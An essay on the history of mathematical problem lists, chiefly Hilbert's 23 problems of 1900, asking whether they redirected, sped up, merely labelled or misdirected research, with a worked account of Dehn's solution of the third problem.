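# Hilbert's Problems and Other Famous Problem Lists: Did They Change What Researchers Worked On?

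## What it means for a list of problems to change research

A problem list is a published set of open questions that its maker recommends to a research community. Mathematicians have produced the best-known ones. In August 1900 David Hilbert, a professor at Göttingen, described ten problems to the second International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris, and he soon published the full set of 23. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a US foundation, named seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who worked mainly in number theory and combinatorics, posed more than a thousand questions in his papers and talks and offered cash prizes for many of them. In 1949 André Weil published the Weil conjectures, which are about how many solutions polynomial equations have in finite number systems. The Langlands program, which Robert Langlands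 began to set out in 1967, is a set of conjectures linking number theory to automorphic forms, a class of highly symmetric functions. In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, researchers have been publishing lists of open problems since the 2010s.

Many accounts credit such lists, especially Hilbert's, with agenda-setting, which means influencing the questions that other researchers work on, as distinct from answering them. In *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993), Jaffe and Quinn called Hilbert's list "very influential in the development of mathematics". In *A Sideways Look at Hilbert’s Twenty-three Problems of 1900*, published for the centenary, the historian Grattan-Guinness suspected that its glamour "may have distorted priorities". Both judgements could be right, since both assume that the list changed what people worked on, but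 it may have influenced rather few researchers.

### Four effects

A list redirects effort when it moves researchers to a question they would otherwise have neglected. Suppose a geometer lists a question about knotted surfaces on which nobody has published for twenty years, and within five years four doctoral students take it up who would have written their theses on something else. A possible real example is the set of research problems that Mauricio Peixoto proposed in September 1962 to a seminar on differential equations at IMPA, the mathematics institute in Rio de Janeiro. *On a List of Ordinary Differential Equations Problems* (Sotomayor, 2018) treats that set as a landmark in the beginnings of Brazilian research on dynamical systems, the study of how systems evolve over time. Sotomayor was there, so he is a good witness to the excitement, but he is less able to judge whether the students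 would have followed Peixoto into the subject without any list.

A list speeds up research when it brings forward an answer that was coming anyway. For example, two teams in 1950 might be on course to prove a theorem by about 1960. If a list gave the theorem new prestige and one team dropped its other work to pursue it, the proof might arrive in 1954. The list would have brought the proof forward by about six years, but the work the team dropped would be left undone.

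In a case of naming, a list only labels work that is already under way. For example, five groups might be working on a conjecture when a famous colleague publishes it as the ninth problem on a list. They then put "the ninth problem" in their papers' titles, but the same people keep doing the same work at the same pace. A historian who counted titles would mistake the new label for a sudden burst of interest.

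A list does harm when it misdirects researchers, drawing their effort away from better questions. For example, a dozen able people might spend ten years on a listed problem that rests on a mistaken assumption, while a more fruitful question nearby is neglected. Milder cases have occurred. Hilbert's statement of his twelfth problem, on extending a theorem about number fields, contained mistakes that "probably delayed progress", according to the Simons Foundation's *Solved, Unsolved and Unsolvable* (2026). On the website that collects Erdős's problems, a problem labeled "open" may already have been solved in an old paper that nobody has yet found. Sawhney and Sellke (2025), in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, report that mathematicians have wasted a good deal of effort on problems solved long before.

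One list may do all of this at once, to different problems. Telling redirecting from misdirecting is particularly hard, because it means judging the value of work that people gave up and so never did. The value of the listed problem is also unclear at the start. Hilbert (1902) conceded in *Mathematical Problems*, the English text of his Paris lecture, that judging a problem's value in advance is "difficult and often impossible". Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write in *FrontierMath Erdős* that many of the Erdős problems that AI systems have solved were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the Erdős website popularised them. That looks like a clear case of redirecting, but Bloom, who runs the site, adds that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques, so it is not obvious that mathematics gained much from the redirection.

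### "Listed and later solved"

A list's solved problems are the usual evidence for its importance, but the Riemann hypothesis shows that they establish little about it. The hypothesis is a claim about where a certain function, closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers, equals zero. Bernhard Riemann posed it in 1859, Hilbert included it in his eighth problem in 1900, and the Clay Institute put it on its own list in 2000. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with Claude, the company's AI model. The International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that a day later specialists in Lean, a language in which software checks a proof step by step, certified the proof of the classical hypothesis.

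The Riemann hypothesis was on both Hilbert's list and the Clay Institute's, and somebody has now solved it, but it was already 41 years old when Hilbert took it up. According to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov had used in 1969 to prove an analogous claim in an easier setting. Hilbert or the Clay Institute deserves some credit for the result only if Stepanov, Alpöge or the people between them would have done something else, or done the same work later, had the problem been on neither list. The order of events can't show whether they would have.

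A list's influence on research is the difference between what happened after it appeared and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it, so a historian has to estimate that, most naturally by looking at similar problems the list-maker left out. Hilbert's lecture contains two. Grattan-Guinness points out that Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-body problem (how three masses move under one another's gravity), both among the most spectacular questions of the day, appear in Hilbert's introduction but not among his 23 problems. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in the 1990s, so a famous problem could hold mathematicians' attention through the century without being on Hilbert's list. The comparison is flawed, though, because Hilbert praised Fermat's problem warmly in the same lecture, where readers of the list would have seen it.

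Counting only the solved problems is also misleading because it leaves out the unsolved ones. Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced AI solutions to mathematical problems as "a numerator without a denominator", and the phrase also fits the folklore about problem lists. For Hilbert's problems, even the number solved is uncertain. In its status report of June 2026, before Alpöge's proof, the Simons Foundation marked seven of the 23 as resolved, five as resolved for some cases, three as unresolved, one as too vague and the remaining seven as "It's complicated". Depending on how one treats partial answers, the success rate is 30%, 52% or higher.

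### Ripe problems and hard ones

Even a complete count of solved problems would mislead about a list's influence if the list-maker had chosen ripe problems, meaning those already within reach of existing or emerging methods. Hilbert more or less recommended choosing such problems when he told his audience that a good one should be difficult enough to entice, "yet not completely inaccessible, lest it mock at our efforts". An expert with sound judgement will therefore tend to list questions that are about to be solved whether or not anybody reads the list.

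In hindsight, at least some of Hilbert's problems look like they were ready to be solved. His student Max Dehn settled the third, on cutting up polyhedra and reassembling them, before the written version of the lecture had appeared. Aleksandr Gelfond and Theodor Schneider independently proved the seventh in 1934, which suggests that the necessary methods were widely available by then, though both men could also have chosen the problem because it was on Hilbert's list. Experts can sometimes tell that a solution is near. Alpöge wrote that earlier work by OpenAI, a rival AI company, had shown him that the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow "was going to fall". But he was looking only a few months ahead, a much shorter span than the century Hilbert was trying to anticipate.

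Some problems on a list may be ripe enough to be solved without it, so counting solutions can overstate the list's effect. Suppose a mathematician publishes a list of 20 problems, and her colleagues solve 12 of them over the next thirty years. A sceptic then finds 20 comparable problems that were not on the list but were open in the same year, in the same fields, and seemed about as promising to experts. If mathematicians solved 10 of these over the same thirty years, the best estimate is that they would also have solved 10 of the listed problems without the list. The list's estimated effect is therefore two additional solutions.

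Even this difference of two is an uncertain estimate of the list's effect. It depends mostly on the two groups being comparable. If the list-maker could see signs of ripeness that the sceptic missed, her problems would have done better anyway, and the true effect is below two. With only 20 problems in each group, chance alone will also often produce a gap of two or three. The same gap can even appear when the list adds no solutions. Suppose that without the list mathematicians would have solved 11 problems in each group, and that the list only drew one successful solver from an unlisted problem to a listed one. The counts would still be 12 and 10, but the total would be 22 with or without the list. The list would have changed what someone worked on, which is agenda-setting, without increasing the number of solved problems.

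Selection can also make a useful list look ineffective, because some list-makers choose the hardest questions in a field. Mathematicians solved only one of the Clay Institute's seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 26 years between their announcement and the claims of November 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. In an extreme case, Bloom chose 68 of 652 open Erdős problems for testing AI systems, based on their interest and apparent difficulty. He and Adamczewski ran five systems with a budget of $300 for each problem. The best solved 3% and the rest solved none. Treating those 68 as a fair sample of Erdős's questions would badly underestimate how many of them are within reach.

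Invented numbers can illustrate this bias too. If colleagues solve 3 of 20 very hard listed problems and 10 of 20 ordinary unlisted ones, the list appears to have led to seven fewer solutions. But if they solve only one of 20 unlisted problems that are just as hard, a comparison with those shows that the list has added two solutions. Hilbert's list seems to include both easier problems, such as the one Dehn solved quickly, and very hard ones, such as the Riemann hypothesis, so the two biases may partly cancel there, though nobody knows by how much.

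Comparing listed problems with unlisted ones of similar difficulty would still not account for the list-maker's standing. Hilbert was among the most respected mathematicians of his generation and worked in the leading department of the day. As the historian Jeremy Gray says in the Simons Foundation's *Hilbert’s 23 Problems at ICM 2026* (2026), "it's not just the problems, it's the place and the person." Hilbert had so many students and visitors at Göttingen that he would have shaped what people worked on even if he had lectured on something else in Paris.

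### Problems, programmes and programmatic conjectures

Some entries on these lists are more precise than others, and this affects how much credit a list-maker can reasonably claim. Hilbert's seventh problem is precise. It asks whether *a* to the power *b* must be transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, when *a* is algebraic (a solution of some such equation) and neither 0 nor 1, and *b* is algebraic and irrational. Such a problem has a settlement criterion, an agreed test of whether somebody has solved it, which in mathematics is an accepted proof or disproof. The Clay Institute had to write all seven of its problems this way because each carried a million-dollar prize. The credit for answering a precise problem goes to the solver, and the list-maker's share depends on whether the listing brought the answer sooner or attracted someone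 who would otherwise not have worked on it.

Hilbert's twenty-third problem calls for the further development of the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics that looks for the curve or surface that makes some quantity as small or as large as possible. Hilbert remarked there that definite and special problems attract mathematicians most, but that he wished to close with a whole field he thought undervalued. Grattan-Guinness objects that this is a research programme and not a problem, and asks why Hilbert did not urge the same for every other branch. He has similar doubts about the second, sixth and fifteenth problems. A programme sets a direction but no end point, so it can neither succeed nor fail, and almost any later work in the area can be credited to it, which makes its influence easy to exaggerate. According to *Open problems in mathematical physics* (2017), for example, the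 eleventh and sixteenth problems gave rise to the modern subjects of quadratic forms and real algebraic curves, but Gauss had written at length on quadratic forms a hundred years before Hilbert's lecture.

A programmatic conjecture, which combines features of both, is a precise conjecture or web of conjectures whose proof would require and organise a new theory. The Weil conjectures and the Langlands program are the standard examples, and Jaffe and Quinn place them among the success stories of mathematical speculation. Mathematicians began publishing such conjectures fairly recently. Fouquet (2023), in *C'est difficile d'y croire*, recalls the number theorist Barry Mazur's observation that conjectures joined proofs, examples and methods as a recognised part of mathematics sometime between 1890 and 1940. Hilbert gave his lecture during that period, so some of its apparent effect may be due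 to a wider change in how mathematicians wrote.

A conjecture may shape the theory that proves it as well as the date of the proof, in which case the list-maker can claim a larger influence. That influence is harder to establish, because one has to ask whether the theory would have been developed without the problem, and in what form. A precise problem can have this effect without anyone planning it. In his lecture, Hilbert credited Fermat's problem with leading Ernst Kummer to ideal numbers, which became central to number theory. But Kummer also worked on reciprocity laws, which concern when equations have solutions in remainder arithmetic, and that work might have led him to ideal numbers anyway.

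People who propose conjectures have to leave some credit for those who prove them. In the successful cases, Jaffe and Quinn argue, the proposer presented the conjecture openly as speculation, and the main credit went to whoever found the proof. If a proposer claims the theorem after only sketching a proof, others have little reason to finish the work, because mathematicians do not reward the same result twice. Jaffe and Quinn call what follows a "dead area". In one of their examples, Henri Poincaré claimed much more than he proved in his founding paper on topology of 1895, and the subject did not really begin to develop for another fifteen or twenty years.

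## Hilbert's list of 1900 and what historians say it did

When the organisers of the 1900 International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris asked Hilbert for a major lecture, he considered replying to an address by Henri Poincaré, the one contemporary whose mathematical range matched his own. Poincaré had written it for the first congress, in Zurich in 1897, on how pure analysis relates to mathematical physics. In a letter of 5 January 1900, Hilbert's friend Hermann Minkowski suggested that he instead list the problems on which mathematicians should test themselves in the coming century. Minkowski wrote that with such a list Hilbert could have "people talking about your lecture decades later" (quoted in Thiele, *Hilbert's Twenty-Fourth Problem*).

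Minkowski, at least, meant the lecture to set an agenda, and he was thinking of Hilbert's standing as well as of mathematics. Corry (1998), in *Los 23 Problemas de Hilbert y su Trasfondo Histórico*, cites a later letter in which Minkowski told Hilbert that he had now taken the reins of mathematics and would be widely recognised as its director general.

### A hurried lecture and a fast printing

Hilbert kept hesitating. At the end of March he asked another friend, Adolf Hurwitz, for his opinion, and Grattan-Guinness thinks Hilbert put off writing the lecture until May or June, in a term when he was teaching ten hours a week. By then he had missed the congress deadline, and the programme went out to members without a talk by him. By mid-July Minkowski was reading proofs of the full text for the Göttingen Academy of Sciences, which very probably did not have it refereed. Minkowski and Hurwitz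 advised Hilbert to shorten the lecture, so he spoke about only ten of the 23 problems.

Hilbert spoke in German on the morning of Wednesday 8 August, to a joint session of the sections on history and on teaching. The congress's official report is available in English on the *1900 ICM* page of MacTutor, the University of St Andrews' history of mathematics site. After Hilbert, the session heard a paper on old Japanese mathematics and a proposal that scientists adopt a universal language. According to Scott's *The International Congress of Mathematicians in Paris* (1900), about 1,000 mathematicians had said they would come but about 250 did, and the section meetings drew 90 people on average. Perhaps one or two hundred people heard Hilbert.

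Scott, who was reporting for the American Mathematical Society, described what followed Hilbert's lecture as "a rather desultory discussion". Giuseppe Peano objected that his Italian colleagues had already produced the kind of axiom system for arithmetic that Hilbert's second problem called for. Rudolf Mehmke, a German mathematician, thought Hilbert had undervalued earlier work on equations of the seventh degree. Scott thought this claim seemed to lack adequate grounds. Two weeks later Hilbert wrote to Hurwitz about the congress and did not mention his lecture.

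The audience may not have known the other thirteen problems in any detail. Graves (2001), in a review of Jeremy Gray's *The Hilbert Challenge*, says the listeners left with a French translation of all 23. But Scott reports that Hilbert referred them to a forthcoming article in Göttingen for the longer list, and her account is safer to rely on because she wrote it within months of the event.

The printed text spread much further than the talk. The Göttingen Academy published all 23 problems in the autumn of 1900, and the *Archiv der Mathematik und Physik* reprinted them in 1901 with three additions. That year a French review also published a condensed version with the ten problems from the talk. By the end of 1902, Léonce Laugel had translated the full paper into French for the congress proceedings, and Mary Newson had translated it into English for the American Mathematical Society. The proceedings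 editors placed it among the plenary lectures because of its importance, although Hilbert had not given it as one.

Early readers disagreed about how much the paper mattered. In September 1900 the American mathematician George Bruce Halsted called it "epoch-making for the history of mathematics" and devoted about half of his report on the congress to it. The Swiss journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* gave the lecture five lines of a five-page report. Georg Wallenberg, who reviewed the paper for the main German reviewing journal, listed the problems by title but accidentally left out three, so his readers learned of only twenty. The quick reprints also partly reflect Hilbert's fame. Grattan-Guinness suspects that the editors of the *Archiv*, a second-rank journal that was launching a new series, wanted his name to raise its prestige.

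### What Hilbert asked of a problem

In the lecture Hilbert said that a good problem should be clear, and difficult but not hopeless. He quoted an old French mathematician who held that a theory is complete only when you can explain it to the first person you meet in the street. Hilbert demanded this clarity even more of a problem, because "what is clear and easily comprehended attracts, the complicated repels us." He also thought a good problem should lead to new mathematics. His example was Johann Bernoulli's challenge to find the curve down which a body slides fastest between two points. Mathematicians solved it quickly, and the calculus of variations grew out of it and similar problems.

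He also required a solution to reach its result in a finite number of logical steps from a finite number of exactly stated assumptions. A proof of impossibility also counted, such as the proof that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compasses. Hilbert was convinced that every definite mathematical problem must be settled in one of these two ways. "In mathematics there is no *ignorabimus*", he told his audience, rejecting the view of the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond that there are things science will never know.

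Much of the list does not meet these standards. Few ordinary people could have understood the twelfth problem, on number fields, and several entries have no definite end. Thiele reads eight of the 23 as research programmes and reports that mathematicians have completely solved twelve of the other fifteen. That is a success rate of 80%, compared with 30% based on the Simons Foundation's marking. Most of the gap comes from different decisions about which entries count as problems and how complete a solution has to be.

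Gray defends the vague entries. The Simons Foundation quotes him saying that if he were Hilbert's lawyer, he would argue that "they're vague for a purpose." In a centenary essay, Gray explains that for Hilbert, solving problems and building theories went together. This is a fair account of how Hilbert worked, but it does not establish what would count as solving the sixth problem, which calls for axioms for physics.

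Hilbert did not judge difficulty especially well. He thought the seventh problem, on transcendental numbers, was extraordinarily hard, and according to Graves he expected the Riemann hypothesis and perhaps Fermat's Last Theorem to be proved first. Two mathematicians solved the seventh in 1934, but Fermat's Last Theorem was not proved until the 1990s and the Riemann hypothesis is still open. So if problems that were already close to being solved inflated the list's record, Hilbert did not choose them for that reason. A mathematician with good taste may pick questions that are close to an answer without knowing it.

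### Where the 23 came from

Many of the problems grew out of Hilbert's own work. Corry sorts the 23 problems into seven on foundations, six on number theory, five on algebra and five on analysis. These groups roughly match the stages of Hilbert's career. He worked on algebraic invariants (expressions that keep their value when coordinates change) until 1893, then on number fields until 1899. He gave his first Göttingen course on the foundations of geometry in the winter of 1898–99, and analysis came next. Bottazzini (2007), in *I problemi di Hilbert*, also connects some of the problems with Hilbert's research at the time on geometry and axioms.

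Some of the problems are directly linked to Hilbert's own work. The fourteenth extends his theorems on invariants. In his haste he forgot to cite a recent contribution by Hurwitz, the friend who was helping him with the paper. He apologised in November and added a paragraph to the 1901 version. For the twenty-third he used the invariant integral, a tool he had developed a few weeks earlier in a lecture course that summer.

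At least five of Hilbert's problems came from other mathematicians. His titles name Georg Cantor (the first problem), Sophus Lie (the fifth), Leopold Kronecker (the twelfth) and Hermann Schubert (the fifteenth), and the eighth centres on Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis, which was already famous. Otto Blumenthal, Hilbert's first doctoral student, therefore went too far when he later wrote that "quite few" of the problems came from the general state of mathematics or from other researchers' concerns, a view Grattan-Guinness endorses. Blumenthal is more convincing if he meant that Hilbert chose and framed even the borrowed problems according to his own interests. For example, Hilbert put Cantor's question about the sizes of infinite sets first because he wanted to begin with the foundations of analysis and geometry.

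The sixth problem fell outside those interests. In the lecture Hilbert asked for axioms for probability, mechanics and "the different branches of physics", without elaborating. The printed version mostly cites work on mechanics and does not discuss electromagnetism, although that had been a major research area for decades and his Göttingen colleague Emil Wiechert had just published a survey of it. Grattan-Guinness concludes that Hilbert did not know physics well in 1900.

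Ewald (2017) objects to treating the list as a collection of puzzles. *Hilbert's wide program*, a lecture he gave in Paris a month before the list's centenary, begins with Blumenthal's description of Hilbert as "the man of problems". Ewald finds a good deal of truth in the description but thinks it hides the philosophical unity of Hilbert's thought, which Hilbert's unpublished writings bring out. If Ewald is right, it is harder to say what the list did, because a mathematician who took up the second problem, on the consistency of arithmetic, may have been responding to the whole axiomatic outlook that Hilbert was also teaching in lectures and books.

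### What he left out

In his preamble Hilbert contrasted two famous problems that he left off the list. He described Fermat's Last Theorem as a free invention of pure thought and the three-body problem as forced on us by astronomy. He also credited Poincaré with the methods that had come out of the three-body problem. Grattan-Guinness points out that the three-body problem could have gone under the sixth problem and asks, half seriously, whether there are really 25 problems rather than 23.

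Some other gaps are more surprising. Graves reports that Gray remarks in his book on how little topology the list contains. Grattan-Guinness does count topology among the branches Hilbert covered, presumably because the sixteenth problem concerns how the pieces of an algebraic curve can be positioned relative to one another. But Hilbert did not take up the broader subject that Poincaré had founded in 1895. He also largely passed over the Italian school of geometry, perhaps because he had trouble reading Italian, and he mentioned numerical mathematics only briefly, in the thirteenth problem.

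The most telling gap in Hilbert's list is integral equations, in which the unknown is a function that appears under an integral sign. No version of the list mentions them, although the official report shows that the Swedish mathematician Ivar Fredholm spoke on inverting definite integrals at the same congress, the day before Hilbert's lecture. Fredholm's work opened the modern theory, and the subject soon became one of the main concerns of Hilbert's own school. Corry dates Hilbert's work on it to between 1902 and 1915. It led to functional analysis, which treats whole functions as points in a space, and to what mathematicians now call Hilbert space.

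Other omissions are more understandable. Grattan-Guinness notes that Hilbert set no problems in matrix theory, mathematical statistics or mathematical logic, but a German encyclopaedia of mathematics begun in the 1890s also gave these subjects little or no space. They became popular from the 1920s onwards. Topology, functional analysis and statistics all flourished despite being missing from the list, which is evidence against the strongest claims for its influence. Weaker claims could still be true, because these fields might have grown faster with Hilbert's endorsement.

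Poincaré never said what he thought of Hilbert's list. He presided over the Paris congress, but Hilbert told Hurwitz that Poincaré was plainly there only out of duty, and he may not have heard the lecture. In 1908 Poincaré gave his own survey of "the future of mathematics" to the international congress in Rome and did not mention any of Hilbert's problems. Grattan-Guinness reads this silence as a criticism of the list for having too many axioms and too few applications. That is plausible, since Poincaré had argued in his own Paris address that mathematicians prove by logic and discover by intuition, but it is still a guess. Poincaré praised Hilbert's book on the foundations of geometry at length in 1902 and 1904, so his silence does not mean that he undervalued Hilbert.

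Grattan-Guinness adds that Poincaré never "explicitly" tackled any of the problems. The qualification is necessary because Poincaré did later work on the subject of the twenty-second problem, uniformisation, which means expressing two variables that satisfy an analytic relation as single-valued functions of one parameter. Hilbert raised the problem because a theorem that Poincaré had proved in 1883 had limitations. In 1907 Poincaré published a proof that removed them for functions of one variable. Hilbert's list may have prompted him to return to his own question, or he may have returned to it independently.

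### Gray's case for the list

Popular accounts claim that the list was very influential. Ezhil K. (2009), in *The most influential speech ever presented in the history of mathematics*, calls its effect on the century's research "extraordinary", but her evidence is mainly the prestige of solving one of the problems and the number of books on the subject.

Gray makes a better case because he names people. He argues that the problems soon drew young researchers into the kind of work Hilbert had hoped to see. In 1904 Sergei Bernstein travelled from Paris to Göttingen to present his solution of the nineteenth problem, on whether solutions to certain differential equations must be analytic, a strong form of smoothness. Gray thinks Ludwig Bieberbach, who solved part of the eighteenth in 1908, wanted the fame that a Hilbert problem could bring. Gray also holds that the problems "surely animated"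 the development of algebraic number theory, and that the nineteenth reopened the study of partial differential equations, which describe quantities that depend on several variables.

The claim about differential equations is the stronger of the two. Mathematicians had known since the 1870s that solutions of the general type of problem need not behave as physical intuition suggests. Hilbert identified a class of equations whose solutions might do so, which gave researchers a new, usable question. Bernstein, who was in another country, took it up within four years and proved the result under the conditions Hilbert had stated. Gray's essay leaves open whether Bernstein would otherwise have worked on something else, but in this case the list came much closer to redirecting research than to naming work already under way.

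Number theory is a doubtful example of the list's influence because Hilbert had already shaped the field in another way. In 1893 the German mathematicians' association commissioned a report on the subject from him and Minkowski. Hilbert's part, published in 1897, surveyed the field and added many new results. Anyone who worked on algebraic numbers after 1900 could build on it. Teiji Takagi, who supplied a crucial step in 1920, had also been Hilbert's student in Göttingen. The list's three problems on number fields may have shown researchers which parts of the report mattered most, but the report and Hilbert's teaching could have stimulated research without them.

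Gray himself qualifies the claim. He writes that Hilbert did not work only on his problems, and neither did most of his many students, who often studied Hilbert space instead.

### Sixty dissertations in Göttingen

Corry tested that point by counting how many of the sixty doctoral theses Hilbert supervised between 1898 and 1915 fell in each field.

| Field | Theses | Nearest problems on the list |
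|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 29 | 19, 20 and 23 for the calculus of variations; none for integral equations |
| Geometry | 12, of which 5 on foundations | 3 and 4 |
| Algebraic number fields | 11, of which 3 directly on the twelfth problem | 9, 11 and 12 |
| Algebraic geometry | 3 | 17 |
| Invariant theory | 1 | 14 |

These add up to 56, and Corry does not give the fields of the other four. Almost half the students wrote on analysis, mainly on the calculus of variations, which is well represented on the list, and on integral equations, which are absent from it. Corry concludes that the list was neither the only nor the greatest source of inspiration for Hilbert and his circle.

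How far the figures support him depends on which theses one counts. Only three of the 60, or 5%, dealt directly with the twelfth problem, and the three in algebraic geometry had a looser connection with the seventeenth. A more generous count would include every thesis in a field where Hilbert had set a problem. Invariant theory, algebraic geometry, number fields and the foundations of geometry account for 20 theses, and the calculus of variations would add an unknown share of the 29 in analysis. That makes at least a third of the total, and possibly much more.

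Even the generous figure would not show that the list had any effect, because both the problems and the thesis topics came from Hilbert's own interests. He was lecturing on number fields and the foundations of geometry before 1900, and his students would have picked up these subjects from him without the Paris lecture. Corry's count also begins in 1898, so some of the theses may be older than the list. To isolate the list's influence, we would need to know whether the mix of topics changed after 1900 by more than the changes in Hilbert's own research would explain.

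The low figure has possible explanations other than the list having little influence. Graves mentions Hilbert's "restraint" in suggesting that his students work on the problems. A supervisor who must get students through their doctorates has good reason not to give them questions that he expects to last for decades. Göttingen students could also learn from Hilbert in person, so they needed the list less than anybody. Readers in Paris, Tokyo or Moscow had only the printed pages, and sixty Göttingen dissertations are very little evidence of how the list affected them. Corry's findings are good evidence against the idea that the list determined what Hilbert's own school worked on, but they don't weaken Gray's claim about Bernstein.

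Corry still gives the list some importance, acknowledging that mathematicians put considerable effort into the problems and that many of the century's ideas came out of that effort. He also concludes more generally that some fields gain prominence more because leading figures hold clear, well-expressed opinions about them than for intrinsic reasons. His numbers are consistent with Hilbert's opinions having had their influence mainly through his teaching, with the list carrying them to people he did not teach.

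### Other verdicts

The mathematicians Michael Atiyah and Vladimir Arnold reached similar conclusions in a volume they helped edit, which the International Mathematical Union commissioned for 2000 and Hilbert's lecture inspired. Davis (2000), in *The Sayings of the Fathers*, quotes Atiyah's view that the influence of the problems "can be exaggerated" and that Hilbert's own work had much more. Arnold thought the influence of Poincaré and of Hermann Weyl "much deeper". Davis quotes no evidence for either remark. Arnold's deserves some weight because he made his name as a student by helping to solve Hilbert's thirteenth problem, which gave him good reason to think well of the list, though he also greatly admired Poincaré. Atiyah's comparison is useful because the lecture, which Hilbert wrote in a few weeks, could be important and still have had less influence than his report on number fields,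 his book on geometry and his theory of integral equations.

Grattan-Guinness worries more about harm. He describes the list as a personal selection that Hilbert wrote up quickly and only partly put in order, and he thinks its brilliance has caused "some snow-blindness" in later mathematicians who try to judge it in its historical setting. He suggests that its glamour may have distorted priorities, which would mean it misdirected researchers, most likely away from applied mathematics. Confirming this would require finding people who gave up applied work for a Hilbert problem, and Grattan-Guinness does not name any. Hilbert himself moved toward applied work, lecturing on several areas of physics in impressive detail from 1904. Time pressure probably explains some of the list's faults, as Thiele argues, but if later mathematicians treated a hasty selection as a guide to the whole subject, its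 haste makes Grattan-Guinness's worry more serious.

In 1930, while Hilbert was still alive, Bieberbach published an analysis of how the Paris lecture had influenced mathematics over the previous thirty years, and Gray discusses it in his book. Bieberbach was close to the events and knew many of the people involved. But he had solved one of the problems himself, so he shared in the prestige he was assessing, and he was writing about the most powerful figure in German mathematics.

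Thiele found something closer to a control case in Hilbert's notebooks, a twenty-fourth problem that Hilbert planned but cancelled before the lecture and never published. It asked for criteria of simplicity for proofs and for a general theory of mathematical proof. Thiele knows of no response to it by anyone except Hilbert, who later developed a theory of proof himself. This does not show that a problem needed to be in print to attract other people. Hilbert may have dropped this one because he could not yet state it well, and a vague problem might have attracted nobody even in print. Other mathematicians also joined him in proof theory in the 1920s, when he presented it as a research programme of his own.

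Gray thinks the list's reputation grew after the Second World War along with that of Bourbaki, a group of mostly French mathematicians who set out to rebuild mathematics on axioms and claimed Hilbert as their forerunner. In 1947 André Weil, one of Bourbaki's founders, quoted Hilbert on the need for problems and singled out three from the list: the fifth, the Riemann hypothesis and the generalisation of Kronecker's theorem. Gray writes that Bourbaki's version of Hilbert was one "created in their own image". Praise from that period is better evidence of how much mathematicians then valued the list than of what mathematicians were working on in 1910.

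## Tracing the solvers of Hilbert's problems

Tracing who solved Hilbert's problems tests the list's influence more directly than looking at its later reputation. For each problem, one can ask whether mathematicians were already working on it before 1900, whether the solver said the list prompted the work, and what later work the solution led to. The second question is the hardest to answer because Gray names the solvers and gives dates but does not quote them on why they chose their problems.

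The solvers had an incentive. Hermann Weyl, in *David Hilbert and his mathematical work* (1944), wrote that solving one of the 23 problems admitted a mathematician to "the honors class of the mathematical community". But Weyl had been Hilbert's student, and his account of how Hilbert won him over doesn't mention the list. Weyl came to Göttingen at eighteen because the director of his school was Hilbert's cousin. He attended a lecture course that he mostly didn't understand, and later spent a summer working through Hilbert's 1897 report on number fields. Weyl also recalled that a mathematician, whose name he had forgotten, once told Hilbert that he had forced everyone to think his problems important. That is agenda-setting, but Hilbert's presence in Göttingen made it possible at least as much as anything he published.

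### Dehn and the third problem

The third problem is whether one can always cut a polyhedron into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into any other polyhedron of the same volume. William Wallace had proved in 1807 that this is possible for polygons of equal area. Euclid knew that a pyramid has a third of the volume of a prism with the same base and height, but every proof relied on a limiting process, such as adding up ever thinner slices. Gauss regretted this in two letters. If cutting always worked for solids, geometers could prove the pyramid result without limits.

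Others were working on the question in the 1890s. In 1896 the French engineer Raoul Bricard published a paper on it, and M. J. M. Hill in London described a family of tetrahedra that can be cut up and reassembled into a cube. Hilbert guessed that this could not be done with every tetrahedron. His student Max Dehn, then 22, proved him right in 1900, as *On Hilbert's fourth problem* (2013) recounts.

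Dehn found an invariant, a quantity that stays the same however one cuts and rearranges a solid. *Introduction to representation theory* (2009) gives it in modern form:

*D* = Σ *l* ⊗ (*β*/π)

The sum runs over the edges of the polyhedron, *l* is the length of an edge, and *β* is the angle between the two faces that meet there. The symbol ⊗ pairs a length with an angle under three rules. Two pairs with the same angle combine by adding their lengths, two pairs with the same length combine by adding their angles, and a pair counts as zero if its angle is a rational multiple of π.

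Suppose we cut a solid in two along a plane. Where the cut crosses an edge, it divides the length and leaves the angle unchanged, and where it runs along an edge, it divides the angle and leaves the length unchanged. In both cases the two new terms add up to the original term. Where the cut passes through the middle of a face, it gives each piece a new edge of the same length, and the two new angles add up to π, so their terms sum to zero. The invariants of the pieces therefore sum to the invariant of the whole, and gluing the pieces together in another arrangement cannot change the total.

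A cube has twelve edges, all with an angle of π/2, so its Dehn invariant is zero. A regular tetrahedron of volume 1 has six edges, each about 2.04 long, and its faces meet at the angle whose cosine is 1/3, about 70.5 degrees. Its invariant is roughly 12.2 ⊗ 0.392, with the angle written as a fraction of π, and this is zero only if the angle is a rational multiple of π. If it were, the powers of the complex number *x* at that angle on the unit circle would eventually return to 1 and repeat. Since *x* + 1/*x* = 2/3, *x*² + 1/*x*² is −14/9 and *x*³ + 1/*x*³ is −46/27. The denominators keep growing as powers of 3, so the powers of *x* never repeat. The tetrahedron's invariant is therefore not zero, and nobody can cut it up and reassemble the pieces into a cube.

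Progress after Dehn's result was slow. In 1965 Sydler, an amateur mathematician, proved the converse, that if two polyhedra have the same volume and the same Dehn invariant, one can always be cut up and reassembled into the other. *Hilbert's 3rd Problem and invariants of 3-manifolds* calls Dehn's answer "really just a start" and also applies the invariant to curved spaces. *On higher scissors congruence* (2022) treats Hilbert's question as the simplest case of a much larger one in K-theory, a branch of algebra, and notes that algebraic reformulations have led to most results of the last fifty years.

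The printed list contributed little to Dehn's solution, which he found before the list was in general circulation. He was writing a thesis on the foundations of geometry under Hilbert, so he could have heard the question from him directly. Bricard and Hill were already working on related questions, so Hilbert probably did no more than speed up the solution.

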